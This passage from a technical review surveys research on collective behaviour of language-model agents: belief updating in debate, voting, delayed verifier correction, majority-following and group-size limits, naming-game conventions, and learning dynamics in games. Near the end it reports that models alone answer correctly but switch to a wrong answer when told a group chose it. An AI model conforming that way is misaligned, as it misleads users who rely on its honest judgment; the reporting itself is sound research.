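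*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tries to infer such a pull from the agents' beliefs. Three copies of one model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds, each reading one neighbour's answers. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial value among the three. In one COVID case, it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The same happened in about a quarter of runs with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Neither averaging model allows an agent's confidence to rise above every initial value.

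Pokharel and Dantu then gave each agent a hidden "anchor", a fixed belief that keeps pulling on it, and fitted the anchors to some runs in order to predict others. For Llama, this explained 44% of the variation in round-to-round changes, against about 5% for either averaging model. For gpt-oss, the anchors made predictions worse than simply assuming the average change every time. So the case for hidden anchors rests mostly on one model, and the authors don't claim to have found them inside it. But neither averaging model did well on new runs either, explaining at most 13% of the variation for any of the three models. (Nor did moving past the starting range make Llama more accurate. Its groups chose the right disease in 43% of runs and the other two models' groups in 57%.)

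Some experiments fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model better. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the model closely tracked the opinions of language-model agents over ten rounds and predicted later rounds from earlier ones. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), He and colleagues judged dialogues between language models largely consistent with it, with Mistral Large as the exception. However, they used a prompt in their Friedkin–Johnsen runs that invited the agents to consider their initial beliefs, so it is less surprising that the agents did. These results also don't necessarily contradict Pokharel and Dantu, because an agent whose anchor equals its first opinion is a Friedkin–Johnsen agent.

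A more direct approach is to measure single updates. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) did this over 73,080 exchanges for eight open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, taking each model's belief from the probabilities it gave to the digits of its answer. The weight an agent effectively places on its peer is the agent's movement divided by the initial gap between them. If an agent at 0.4 hears 0.6 and moves to 0.5, the weight is 0.5. If it moves to 0.7, the weight is 1.5, and if it moves away to 0.35, the weight is −0.25. Dhayalkar found negative weights and moves beyond the range of the opinions shown, neither of which averaging can produce, whatever weights it uses. Modellers of human groups have long allowed for agents that move apart, and *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists this "distancing" among the basic mechanisms of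 opinion change.

The exchanges also shifted the average belief, which matters more in the long run. If each step raises a group's average by 0.01, the group goes from 0.3 to near certainty in 70 steps, whether or not the claim is true. When Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents with the fitted rules, populations based on four of the eight models ended up confident in false claims, and the network's connectivity explained almost none of the outcome. Simulated populations of small models are weak evidence about groups of frontier systems. The paper's title also overstates the result, since a network can have little effect on where beliefs end up and still determine how fast they get there, as it did in the work of Yazici and colleagues.

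### Debate and voting

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own for a few rounds and then vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from revising and how much from voting.

In Choi and colleagues' model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for each time it saw that answer. Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right, which brings the counts to 9 and 6 and leaves the probability at 0.6. If all five happen to be right, the probability rises to 11/15, or about 0.73. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or about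 0.47. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, if that belief equals the average belief of the agents it observes. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition in every round, because they all add the same answers to their counts.

This is also averaging, except that the agents see sampled answers rather than beliefs, and each new round carries less weight as the counts grow. The result depends on the assumption that a wrong answer persuades exactly as well as a right one, however good the argument for either.

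Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy even when no agent persuades another. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. But if a neutral debate first brings all five to the same answer, their votes are no longer independent, and the majority is right only 60% of the time, by the same argument as in the voter model.

The experimental results mostly fit the theorem. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a plain vote without debate 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But on arithmetic questions, five Qwen agents that all read one another scored 67% after three rounds of debate and a vote, compared with 81% for a single agent. A neutral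 process is unlikely to produce a drop that large, so debate was probably harmful there. Debate did beat voting on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%, when the agents had different personas (a doctor, a psychologist and so on).

Choi and colleagues also deliberately broke the neutrality. When they locked each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, five rounds of debate scored 83% instead of 71%. This method requires already knowing the correct answer. When they used the previous round's majority as a guide instead, the score after two rounds rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, only about the same as the plain vote.

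Not every task is neutral to begin with. In the logic-puzzle debates of Wu, Li and Li, agents left wrong majorities more readily than correct ones, which pushes a group towards the truth. A likely reason is that an agent can check a proposed solution against the rules of the puzzle, so a correct answer has an advantage beyond the number of agents that give it. (How much of the agreement in such debates is persuasion at all is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

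### Correction that arrives late

A designer can try to supply the missing push towards the truth with a verifier, a program or model that checks the agents' beliefs and corrects them. Checking takes time, so the agents' beliefs may have changed by the time a correction arrives. Igor Itkin analysed this situation in a 2026 preprint.

Let each agent's error be its belief minus the correct value. In each round, every agent moves towards its neighbours, and the verifier pulls it towards the correct value. The *graph Laplacian*, L, describes the movement towards neighbours. It is a table with one row and one column per agent. Each diagonal entry is that agent's number of neighbours, the entries for linked pairs are −1, and the rest are zero. Multiplying L by the list of errors gives, for each agent, the sum of its differences from its neighbours.

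If both movements rely on beliefs that are d rounds old, the errors e follow the rule

e(t+1) = e(t) − ηL e(t−d) − ηκ e(t−d),

where η is the step size and κ is the verifier's strength. Delay zero means that the correction uses current beliefs.

All the agents appear in one another's equations, but for mutual links one can separate them. For three agents in a line, L multiplies the pattern of errors (1, 1, 1) by 0, the pattern (1, 0, −1) by 1, and the pattern (1, −2, 1) by 3. Any set of errors is a sum of these three patterns, and they don't affect one another. The size x of each one follows its own equation,

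x(t+1) = x(t) − b x(t−d),

where b = η(μ + κ) and μ is the pattern's multiplier (its eigenvalue). The number b is the total strength of correction that the pattern receives, from neighbours and verifier together.

With no delay, each round multiplies x by 1 − b, so the error dies out for any b between 0 and 2. With a delay, the correction goes on pushing in the old direction after the error has already crossed zero. To find the limit, look for the strength at which the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking, as x(t) = cos(θt), where θ is the angle by which the wave advances each round. Over one round, x then changes by −2 sin(θ/2) sin(θ(t + ½)). According to the rule, it changes by −b cos(θ(t − d)). The two waves have the same height if b = 2 sin(θ/2). They have the same timing if θ(t + ½) is a quarter-turn, or π/2, ahead of θ(t − d), which requires θ = π/(2d + 1). Substituting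 this into the first condition gives the limit

b = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

Faster waves can also satisfy the timing condition, but only at larger b. Every disturbance dies out below the limit, and the system remains unstable everywhere above it.

| Delay in rounds | Largest safe total correction | Length of one swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
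| 3 | 0.445 | 14 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

Itkin acknowledges that this is a special case of known results. S. A. Kuruklis published the exact stability region for this kind of delay equation in 1994, and in 2004 Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray derived the counterpart for agents that adjust continuously.

Suppose the delay is two rounds and the error has been 1 for the last three rounds. With a total correction of 0.5, just below the limit, the error then goes 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.75, −0.5, −0.13, 0.25, 0.5, 0.56. Its next extremes are −0.41 and 0.28, so it is slowly dying out. With a total correction of 0.7, the error goes 0.3, −0.4, −1.1, −1.31, −1.03, −0.26, 0.66, 1.38, 1.56, and its next extremes are −1.82 and 2.14, so it is growing. If the information were current, 0.7 would be the better choice, because it would remove 70% of the error each round.

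In a network, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue reaches the limit first. If the line of three agents has a step size of 0.12 and a verifier of strength 1, the total corrections for its three patterns are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.48. The group is stable at delay two. At delay three, 0.48 exceeds the limit of 0.445, and the pattern in which the middle agent errs in the opposite direction to its neighbours starts to grow. Without the verifier, the largest total would be 0.36, and the three agents would reach agreement at delay three, though not necessarily on the truth.

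Weakening the verifier leaves the agents further from the truth. Itkin's full equation includes a constant push from sources that keep supplying errors, and in each pattern the agents settle at a distance from the truth equal to that push divided by μ + κ. A stronger verifier therefore leaves a smaller error, provided the loop remains stable. A safer way to strengthen correction is to add agents whose outputs are fixed at the truth. Removing their rows and columns from L can't raise its largest eigenvalue or lower its smallest. When one end of the line is fixed at the truth, the largest eigenvalue falls from 3 to 2.62 and the smallest rises from 0 to 0.38.

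The two movements can have different delays. If agents see one another's current beliefs and only the verifier is slow, a different formula applies, and the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue is the one to check for stability. Itkin's September revision gives a counterexample to the June 2026 abstract's claim that equal delays are the most unstable case. In the counterexample, a pattern gets a correction of 0.1 from neighbours and 0.784 from the verifier. If both corrections are one round late, their total of 0.884 is below the limit of 1 and the error dies out. If the neighbours' correction is immediate and the verifier's is two rounds late, the error grows.

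### Experiments with late correction

Itkin's main experiment with language models used eight questions with numerical answers and six open models. A program outside the models took each agent's current estimate, subtracted half of the agent's error from either the current round or five rounds earlier, and gave the agent the result as a suggestion. The prompt told the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. The correction factor of 0.5 is below the limit of 2 for immediate feedback but above the limit of 0.285 for a delay of five rounds, so the estimates of agents given delayed feedback should have swung back and forth.

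Delaying the correction generally made the error vary more over a run. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error was about five times as large with the delay, and it was larger on all eight questions. The increase was clear for five of the six models, but the result for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, was not statistically significant. Estimates overshot the truth in both directions in 58% to 100% of the delayed runs, depending on the model, and in at most 4% of the runs without the delay.

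This was an exploratory analysis of all runs. Itkin had planned to compare only runs in which the estimates moved by a minimum amount, but that left two of the models with no undelayed runs. The larger problem is that the outside program imposed the rule under test, so the experiment shows that language models will pass on a late correction, but not that a verifier in an ordinary debate corrects them in this way. The runs were also only about 20 rounds long, too short to tell a lasting oscillation from one that is dying out.

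In the June abstract, Itkin wrote that experiments on five open models confirmed the predicted oscillations, and that the effect disappeared when agents answered factual questions with evidence. In September, Itkin reported that the older factual experiments were inconclusive and that their code had mislabelled the delays. A new study used 400 factual questions. Three agents faced four peers that always gave wrong answers, with a verifier whose information was either current or five rounds old. The study tested whether the share of wrong agents fluctuated more with the delay, but the agents often declined to answer, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one counts the abstentions, the average change in the fluctuation could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on one set of questions and from −0.14 to +0.13 on the other. The results therefore can't show whether delay increased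 or reduced the fluctuations.

The June explanation for the missing effect was that the share of errors can't overshoot zero, because an agent can't be more than fully correct. Itkin shows that this explanation holds only if nothing keeps producing new errors. If new errors arrive at a steady rate and correction comes one round late, the amount of error can repeat the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever without falling below zero.

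## Following the majority: group size and tipping points

Agents that must choose between two labels can't compromise on a value in between, as agents that exchange probabilities can. If the labels are equally good and each agent tends to copy what most of the others chose, a small early lead for one label can lead the whole group to choose it. Whether it does depends on how strongly the agents copy, how many there are, and how many of the others each one sees.

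### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured how strongly language models follow a majority. They gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless letters. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it all the other agents' current letters, and asked which letter it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. Most models lean towards one of the two letters, so the researchers kept swapping the letters at random to cancel out this bias.

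The state of the group is m, the share of agents holding the first letter minus the share holding the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks the first letter is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(b m)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The number b is the *majority force*. At b = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very large b it always joins the majority. (In the voter model, the probability of picking a letter simply equals its share, so the majority has no extra pull.)

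The group is at rest on average when agents pick each letter exactly as often as they already hold it, which gives the equation

m = tanh(b m).

An even split (m = 0) always solves the equation. Near an even split, tanh(b m) is about b m. If b is below 1, a small lead therefore shrinks, and the group has no lasting majority. If b is above 1, a small lead grows, so the even split is unstable and two stable majorities appear, one for each letter.

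Suppose b is 1.2 and 55 of 100 agents hold the first letter, so m is 0.1. The next agent picks that letter with probability 0.56, slightly more than its current share, so the lead tends to grow. If 95 agents hold it, the probability is only 0.90, so the lead tends to shrink. These tendencies balance at m ≈ 0.66, when about 83 agents hold one letter and 17 hold the other. Individual agents keep switching, but the proportions stay roughly constant. If b were 0.8 and 55 agents held the first letter, the next agent would pick it with probability 0.54, and the lead would fade.

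The same equation describes the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which each atom tends to point the way most of the others do. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every language model tested follows this equation, but the 2025 preprint reports one exception, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went somewhat against small majorities.

### Why unanimity has a size limit

A group with a stable majority can still contain dissenters. When nearly all agents agree, each update still produces the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2b), so a group of N agents contains about N × e^(−2b) dissenters at any time. The group reaches unanimity easily only if that number is below about one, which requires b to exceed half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations.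 The time a group needs to become unanimous grows with the logarithm of its size above the threshold but exponentially below it, where a large group will in practice never become unanimous.

Even a constant majority force therefore limits the size of a unanimous group, to about 55 agents for b = 2 and about 400 for b = 3. But for most models the measured force also fell as the group grew, so the limit is the size at which the falling force meets the rising threshold for unanimity. If the force drops below 1, the group loses its majority as well.

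In groups of 50, with ten updates per agent on average, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Meta's Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time. In another test, 150 copies of Llama split into two groups whenever they failed to agree, and the same rule applied to each new group. After several rounds, this produced smaller groups that stayed together, including one of 25.

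*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. ScienceAlert gives the same limits for the published version as the preprint does.

| Model | Approximate largest group that agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

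Losing count in a long list doesn't explain the weaker models' limits. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by asking the models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence, without any social framing. On sequences of 201 letters with varied proportions, every model was right at least 94% of the time. On sequences of 501 letters close to an even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 75%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was far worse at joining a majority.

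The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge. De Marzo and colleagues compare this limit with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain at most about 150 to 200 stable relationships. The comparison is loose, because maintaining relationships is a very different task from choosing between two letters after reading a list.

### When the agents lean one way

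De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" to "pizza" against "pasta". Because real options are rarely neutral, they added a bias h to the formula, which makes the probability of choosing the first opinion ½[1 + tanh(b(m + h))].

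With b = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If at least about 40% of the group starts with that opinion, the group moves to a majority of nearly 99% for it. If fewer do, the pull of the majority outweighs the bias, and the group settles with more than 96% holding the second opinion. A majority against the bias is stable only while the bias is small enough. For b = 2, the limit is h ≈ 0.27, where an agent that sees an even split would pick the first opinion about 74% of the time. Above that limit, the group ends up with a majority for the first opinion wherever it starts.

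For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where either majority was stable, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers also started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion they leaned away from, and the formula correctly identified which groups kept that majority and which returned to the opinion they favored. Gemma groups settled on "renewable energy" from every starting split. Between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they chose the first from an even split but almost always kept the second if 90% of agents started with it.

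Such a group also shows hysteresis, meaning that removing the cause of a shift in its majority is not enough to reverse the shift. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. A group with two stable majorities could stay with the one these agents had pushed it towards. The remaining agents had no memory of the added agents, but each still saw the resulting majority.

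The paper calls these outcomes "misaligned", meaning that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful. The exact range also depends on the wording of the prompt, and a pair with two stable majorities under one wording may have only one under another.

In the supplement to this preprint, which covers three models tested with 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias tended to shrink. The weakening that set the earlier limits on group size may therefore be specific to older models or to a prompt about meaningless letters, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which.

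### The naming game

In all these experiments, each agent sees the whole group, but elsewhere an agent often knows only the few others it has dealt with. The standard model of this is the *naming game*. A program draws two agents at random from a population, and each says a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Then the program draws another pair.

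Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play the naming game, mostly in groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger population. Groups of all four models still settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds (a round has as many encounters as there are agents), while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

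Although the letters were equally good, some won much more often than others, even when an agent with no history showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias through the first encounters of Llama 3.1 agents that could say Q or M. On its first turn, an agent said M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. There was still no clear preference on the second turn, when agents that had matched nearly always kept their letter and agents that had failed to match nearly always switched. By the third turn, the share of M had risen to 56%.

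The asymmetry came from how the model responded to mixed histories. An agent that had said Q to a partner's M, and then M to a partner's Q, chose Q next 45% of the time. An agent that had said M to a partner's Q, and then Q to a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. Testing an agent with an empty memory can't reveal this difference, because it appears only after a mixed history. Once M has a slight lead, agents meet it more often in successful encounters, and the lead grows.

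### Committed minorities

Agents that never change their answer can overturn an established convention if they make up enough of the group. Ashery and colleagues took groups in which every agent's memory contained only one letter and added agents that always said the other. The rest of the group adopted the new letter when the share of these committed agents exceeded a critical value, and below that value the result was a mixture of the two letters.

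The critical share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2, where the committed agents had to be the majority. Replacing the letter that tends to win required more committed agents than replacing the one that tends to lose. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the latter even without committed agents. Theoretical models put the critical share between 10% and 40%, and a controlled experiment with people found about 25%.

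A unanimous group can therefore be very stable, barely stable or unstable, and it looks the same in each case until someone disturbs it. Most of these thresholds also depend on a time limit, because Ashery and colleagues counted only changes that happened within 30 rounds. A smaller minority might succeed given more time.

### A mean-field model built from real choices

Running thousands of language models through thousands of encounters is expensive. The same three researchers, joined by the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, found a way round this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which appeared in *PNAS* in August 2026. (Ashery signs that paper as Ariel Flint.)

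The researchers limited the game to two words and each agent's memory to its last five encounters. Each partner says one of the two words, so an encounter has four possible outcomes, and there are only 1,365 possible memories, counting the shorter ones at the start. For each memory, the researchers wrote the corresponding prompt and recorded the probability the model gave each word. A simulated agent then only had to look up the probabilities for its current memory. They did this for GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and checked that the simulations closely matched games between the actual models. The eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", came from earlier work on social bias in language models.

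The same probabilities give a mean-field model. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, it changes according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term covers agents that leave memory k through a new encounter, and the double sum covers agents that arrive at memory k. Agents with memories i and j meet at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the agent with memory i ends up with memory k. The equation has no random term, so a very large population that starts with empty memories can follow only one path.

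Complete agreement on either word is a fixed point of this equation. To see when this agreement is stable, suppose everyone says A and one agent happens to say B. The speaker and the partner each keep a record of the mismatch for five more encounters. If each record adds 0.08 to its holder's chance of saying B, the slip leads on average to 2 × 5 × 0.08 = 0.8 further slips, and the disturbance dies out. If each record adds 0.12, the average is 1.2, and B spreads. The full calculation, which also accounts for the record's position in memory and for combinations of records, uses the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian. Because the model uses continuous time, agreement is stable if that eigenvalue is below zero.

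For each model and pair, Flint and colleagues call the word that wins more often the strong word and the other the weak one.

| Model and pair | Stability of the two agreements | What the groups do |
|---|---|---|
| Most combinations | Strong stable, weak either unstable or stable | Large groups always agree on the strong word |
| QwQ, "husband" and "wife" | Strong stable, weak borderline | Large groups agree on the strong word, but a few small ones never settle |
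| Llama, "old" and "young" | One unstable, one borderline | Large groups can stay mixed |
| Llama, "less" and "more" | Both unstable | Large groups stay mixed |

When agreement on either word is stable, the outcome depends on which basin of attraction the population starts in. A population with empty memories starts in the strong word's basin, and if it is large enough, chance will not move it into the other. In the last case in the table, Llama's responses push the population away from agreement on either word, so the words keep competing however long the agents interact.

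### How the group changes an individual bias

With 24 agents, interaction could amplify, create or reverse a bias. A word that agents slightly favoured at the start could win far more often than their first choices would suggest. GPT-4o agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" agreed on "African" in most runs. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". The standard naming-game model, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only the first effect, amplification.

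The effects differed so much between models that results from one can't be used to predict another's. Agents of all four models started with almost the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi agents then agreed on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents agreed on "his".

The strong word won more reliably in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the probability that "African" won was 0.599 with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. As in Tanaka's groups choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", chance can outweigh a slight bias when the group is small, but not when it is large. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

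A system could produce the same winner every time with a thousand agents even if both words sometimes win with ten, so a developer who tests only the smaller group might wrongly conclude that the system is neutral. As in the opinion study, Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and collective preference. They make no claim about which word should win.

### Why large groups can be both divided and predictable

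Large groups of most models fail to agree in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiments, but large groups in the naming game nearly always agree, and on a predictable word. Much of the difference comes from what each agent sees. De Marzo's agents read a list of the whole group, so a larger group changes their input and, for many models, weakens their response. An agent in the naming game remembers five encounters, whether the population has 24 members or 10,000, so adding agents doesn't change its response and only reduces the role of chance. Flint and colleagues draw this distinction between global and local information.

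The experiments also measure different outcomes. De Marzo's team tested whether every agent ends up with the same letter, and swapped the labels so that no letter had an advantage. Flint's team tested which word wins, and counted a group as agreed once 98% of recent encounters matched. A group of a thousand agents with five dissenters would meet Flint's threshold but not De Marzo's requirement that every agent agree.

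The magnet equation can produce both results at once. Suppose the majority force is constant at 2 and a slight bias makes an agent facing an even split pick the favoured option 52% of the time. Starting from an even split, the favoured option gains the majority in about 66% of groups of 100, 90% of groups of 1,000 and practically all groups of 10,000. The bias is equally strong in each, but the random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. A group of 1,000 would still contain about 20 dissenters at any moment and would almost never be unanimous. Since a larger group can be more predictable but less likely to agree unanimously, a designer needs to know whether predictability or unanimity matters.

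Every group in these studies consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet or see any other. Mixed groups and sparse networks may behave differently. The mean-field analysis covers only two words, because the number of possible memories grows quickly as words are added. The models are also old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even GPT-5 mini, one of the newest, ran at its minimum reasoning setting. In a version of the naming game where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, the winning word still became more predictable as the group grew, but Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether biases reverse in that version too.

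None of the tasks had a correct answer that could pull the agents away from a majority. In a related preprint, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia tested questions that do have correct answers, such as which of two lines matches a third in length. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the models were always right when alone, but began to give the wrong answer once they were told in the prompt that a group had chosen it. They did so more often when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

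## Agents that learn from each other: convergence and cycles

In the naming game, the language models' parameters stayed fixed, so Flint and colleagues could record the models' responses once and reuse them in every simulation. This doesn't work for agents that train while they interact, because each agent's responses change as the others' do.

A single agent that learns by gradient descent has a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Under broad conditions, this process ends at a low point of the loss. When two agents learn, each one's loss also depends on the other's parameters, so every step by one agent changes the loss the other is trying to lower. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, point out that the usual guarantee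 then fails. One of their examples is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Each improvement in the second network changes the first network's target.

### Two agents and the product xy

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to a game in which each agent chooses one number. The first agent chooses x to minimize the product xy, and the second chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither agent can gain by changing its number alone.

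The slope of xy in the x direction is y, so the first agent lowers x at a speed of y. The slope in the y direction is x, so the second agent raises y at a speed of x. From x = 1 and y = 0, the second agent raises y. Once y is positive, the first agent lowers x until x is negative, and the second agent then lowers y. If both adjust continuously, the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the agents circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

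Training programs move in steps. If both agents step at once with step size s, the rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) − s y(t) and y(t+1) = y(t) + s x(t).

Squaring and adding these cancels the cross terms, so the new squared distance is 1 + s² times the old one. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + s²) per step. At s = 0.1, this is 0.5% per step, which compounds to 64% over 100 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. The continuous path is a circle, and a straight step along its tangent ends outside the circle.

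Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With s = 0.01, the agents need 1,000 steps to turn through about the same angle, and the distance still grows by 5%. By the earlier test for damping, a small enough step works if every eigenvalue of the undamped system has a real part below 1. Here the eigenvalues are 1 ± i, so the real part is exactly 1 and no step is small enough.

Suppose the agents instead take turns, so that the second responds to the x that the first has just chosen. Then x² + y² − s xy stays exactly constant. For any s below 2, the points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, so the agents stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never reach it. Bailey and colleagues prove the general version for two-agent zero-sum games of this product form in which each agent has many parameters.

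To reach the equilibrium, the agents can look ahead. In an *optimistic* gradient step, each agent assumes that its gradient will change by as much in the next round as it did in the last. If y was 0.5 and is now 0.6, the first agent acts as if it were 0.7. The rule becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − s[2y(t) − y(t−1)] and y(t+1) = y(t) + s[2x(t) − x(t−1)].

Because the gradient keeps turning, this correction tilts each step towards the inside of the circle. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that such agents end up near the equilibrium, and *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved that they converge to it exponentially fast. In the xy game they converge for any s below about 0.58.

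An older related method, *extragradient*, takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to take the real step from the original position. Gidel and colleagues trace the idea to 1963, when Polyak proposed "extrapolated" prices to provide stability.

The table shows the distance from equilibrium in the xy game with s = 0.1, for agents that start at a distance of 1. The optimistic agents take an ordinary first step because they have no earlier gradient to compare with.

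| Learning rule | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating steps | between 0.98 and 1.03 | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.61 | 0.006 |

### Attraction and rotation

Balduzzi and colleagues extend this analysis to any number of agents with smooth losses. They list the gradient of every agent's loss with respect to its own parameters and take the Jacobian of that list. For the xy game, the list is (y, −x), and the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Any such matrix H splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part,

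S = ½(H + Hᵀ) and A = ½(H − Hᵀ),

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. If the agents are a small displacement v away from a fixed point, gradient descent moves them by −Hv. The part of this movement that points back towards the fixed point depends on vᵀHv, which equals vᵀSv because vᵀAv is always zero. In continuous time, then, only the symmetric part changes the distance from the fixed point. The antisymmetric part moves the agents sideways.

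In the xy game S is zero, so the motion is pure rotation. If both agents try to minimise xy, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and A is zero instead. If x and y start equal, both then approach zero. From any other start, one goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity, so a symmetric part can repel as well as attract.

Most games have both parts. Suppose each agent in the original xy game also incurs a penalty of c/2 times the square of its own number. This adds c to both diagonal entries of S, and the circle becomes an inward spiral. Simultaneous steps now converge as long as the step size s is below 2c/(1 + c²), which is about 0.198 for c = 0.1. With s = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium falls by 39% over 100 steps. With s = 0.3, it grows more than fourfold, because the rotation carries the agents outwards faster than the penalty pulls them in. Strong rotation therefore limits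 agents to small steps, so they learn slowly even when they converge.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game with S = 0 everywhere *Hamiltonian*, after the equations that describe planets and frictionless pendulums. Half the squared length of the gradient list stays constant in such a game, as energy does in an orbit. Their training method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a multiple of Aᵀ times the gradient list to the ordinary gradient. In the xy game, this extra term points directly at the equilibrium. In their small GAN test, simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, but the adjusted version converged quickly. However, the adjustment requires knowing how each agent's gradient depends on the others' parameters. A developer who trains both networks can compute this, but separate companies whose agents meet in a market usually can't.

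### Games in which learning settles

Convergence guarantees always concern a class of games together with a learning rule.

In a *potential game*, A is zero everywhere. All the agents' gradients are then slopes of a single function, the potential, even though the agents may have different losses. If the agents all take small enough gradient steps at the same time, they descend this function and reach one of its low points, if it has any, or occasionally a saddle. Cournot's market is a potential game, but four of Theocharis's firms still cycled when they all jumped to their best responses at once. If they follow their gradients instead, they converge for any step size below 2/(n + 1), which is 0.4 for four firms.

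In a *strictly monotone* game, the gradient list g satisfies

[g(w) − g(v)] · (w − v) > 0

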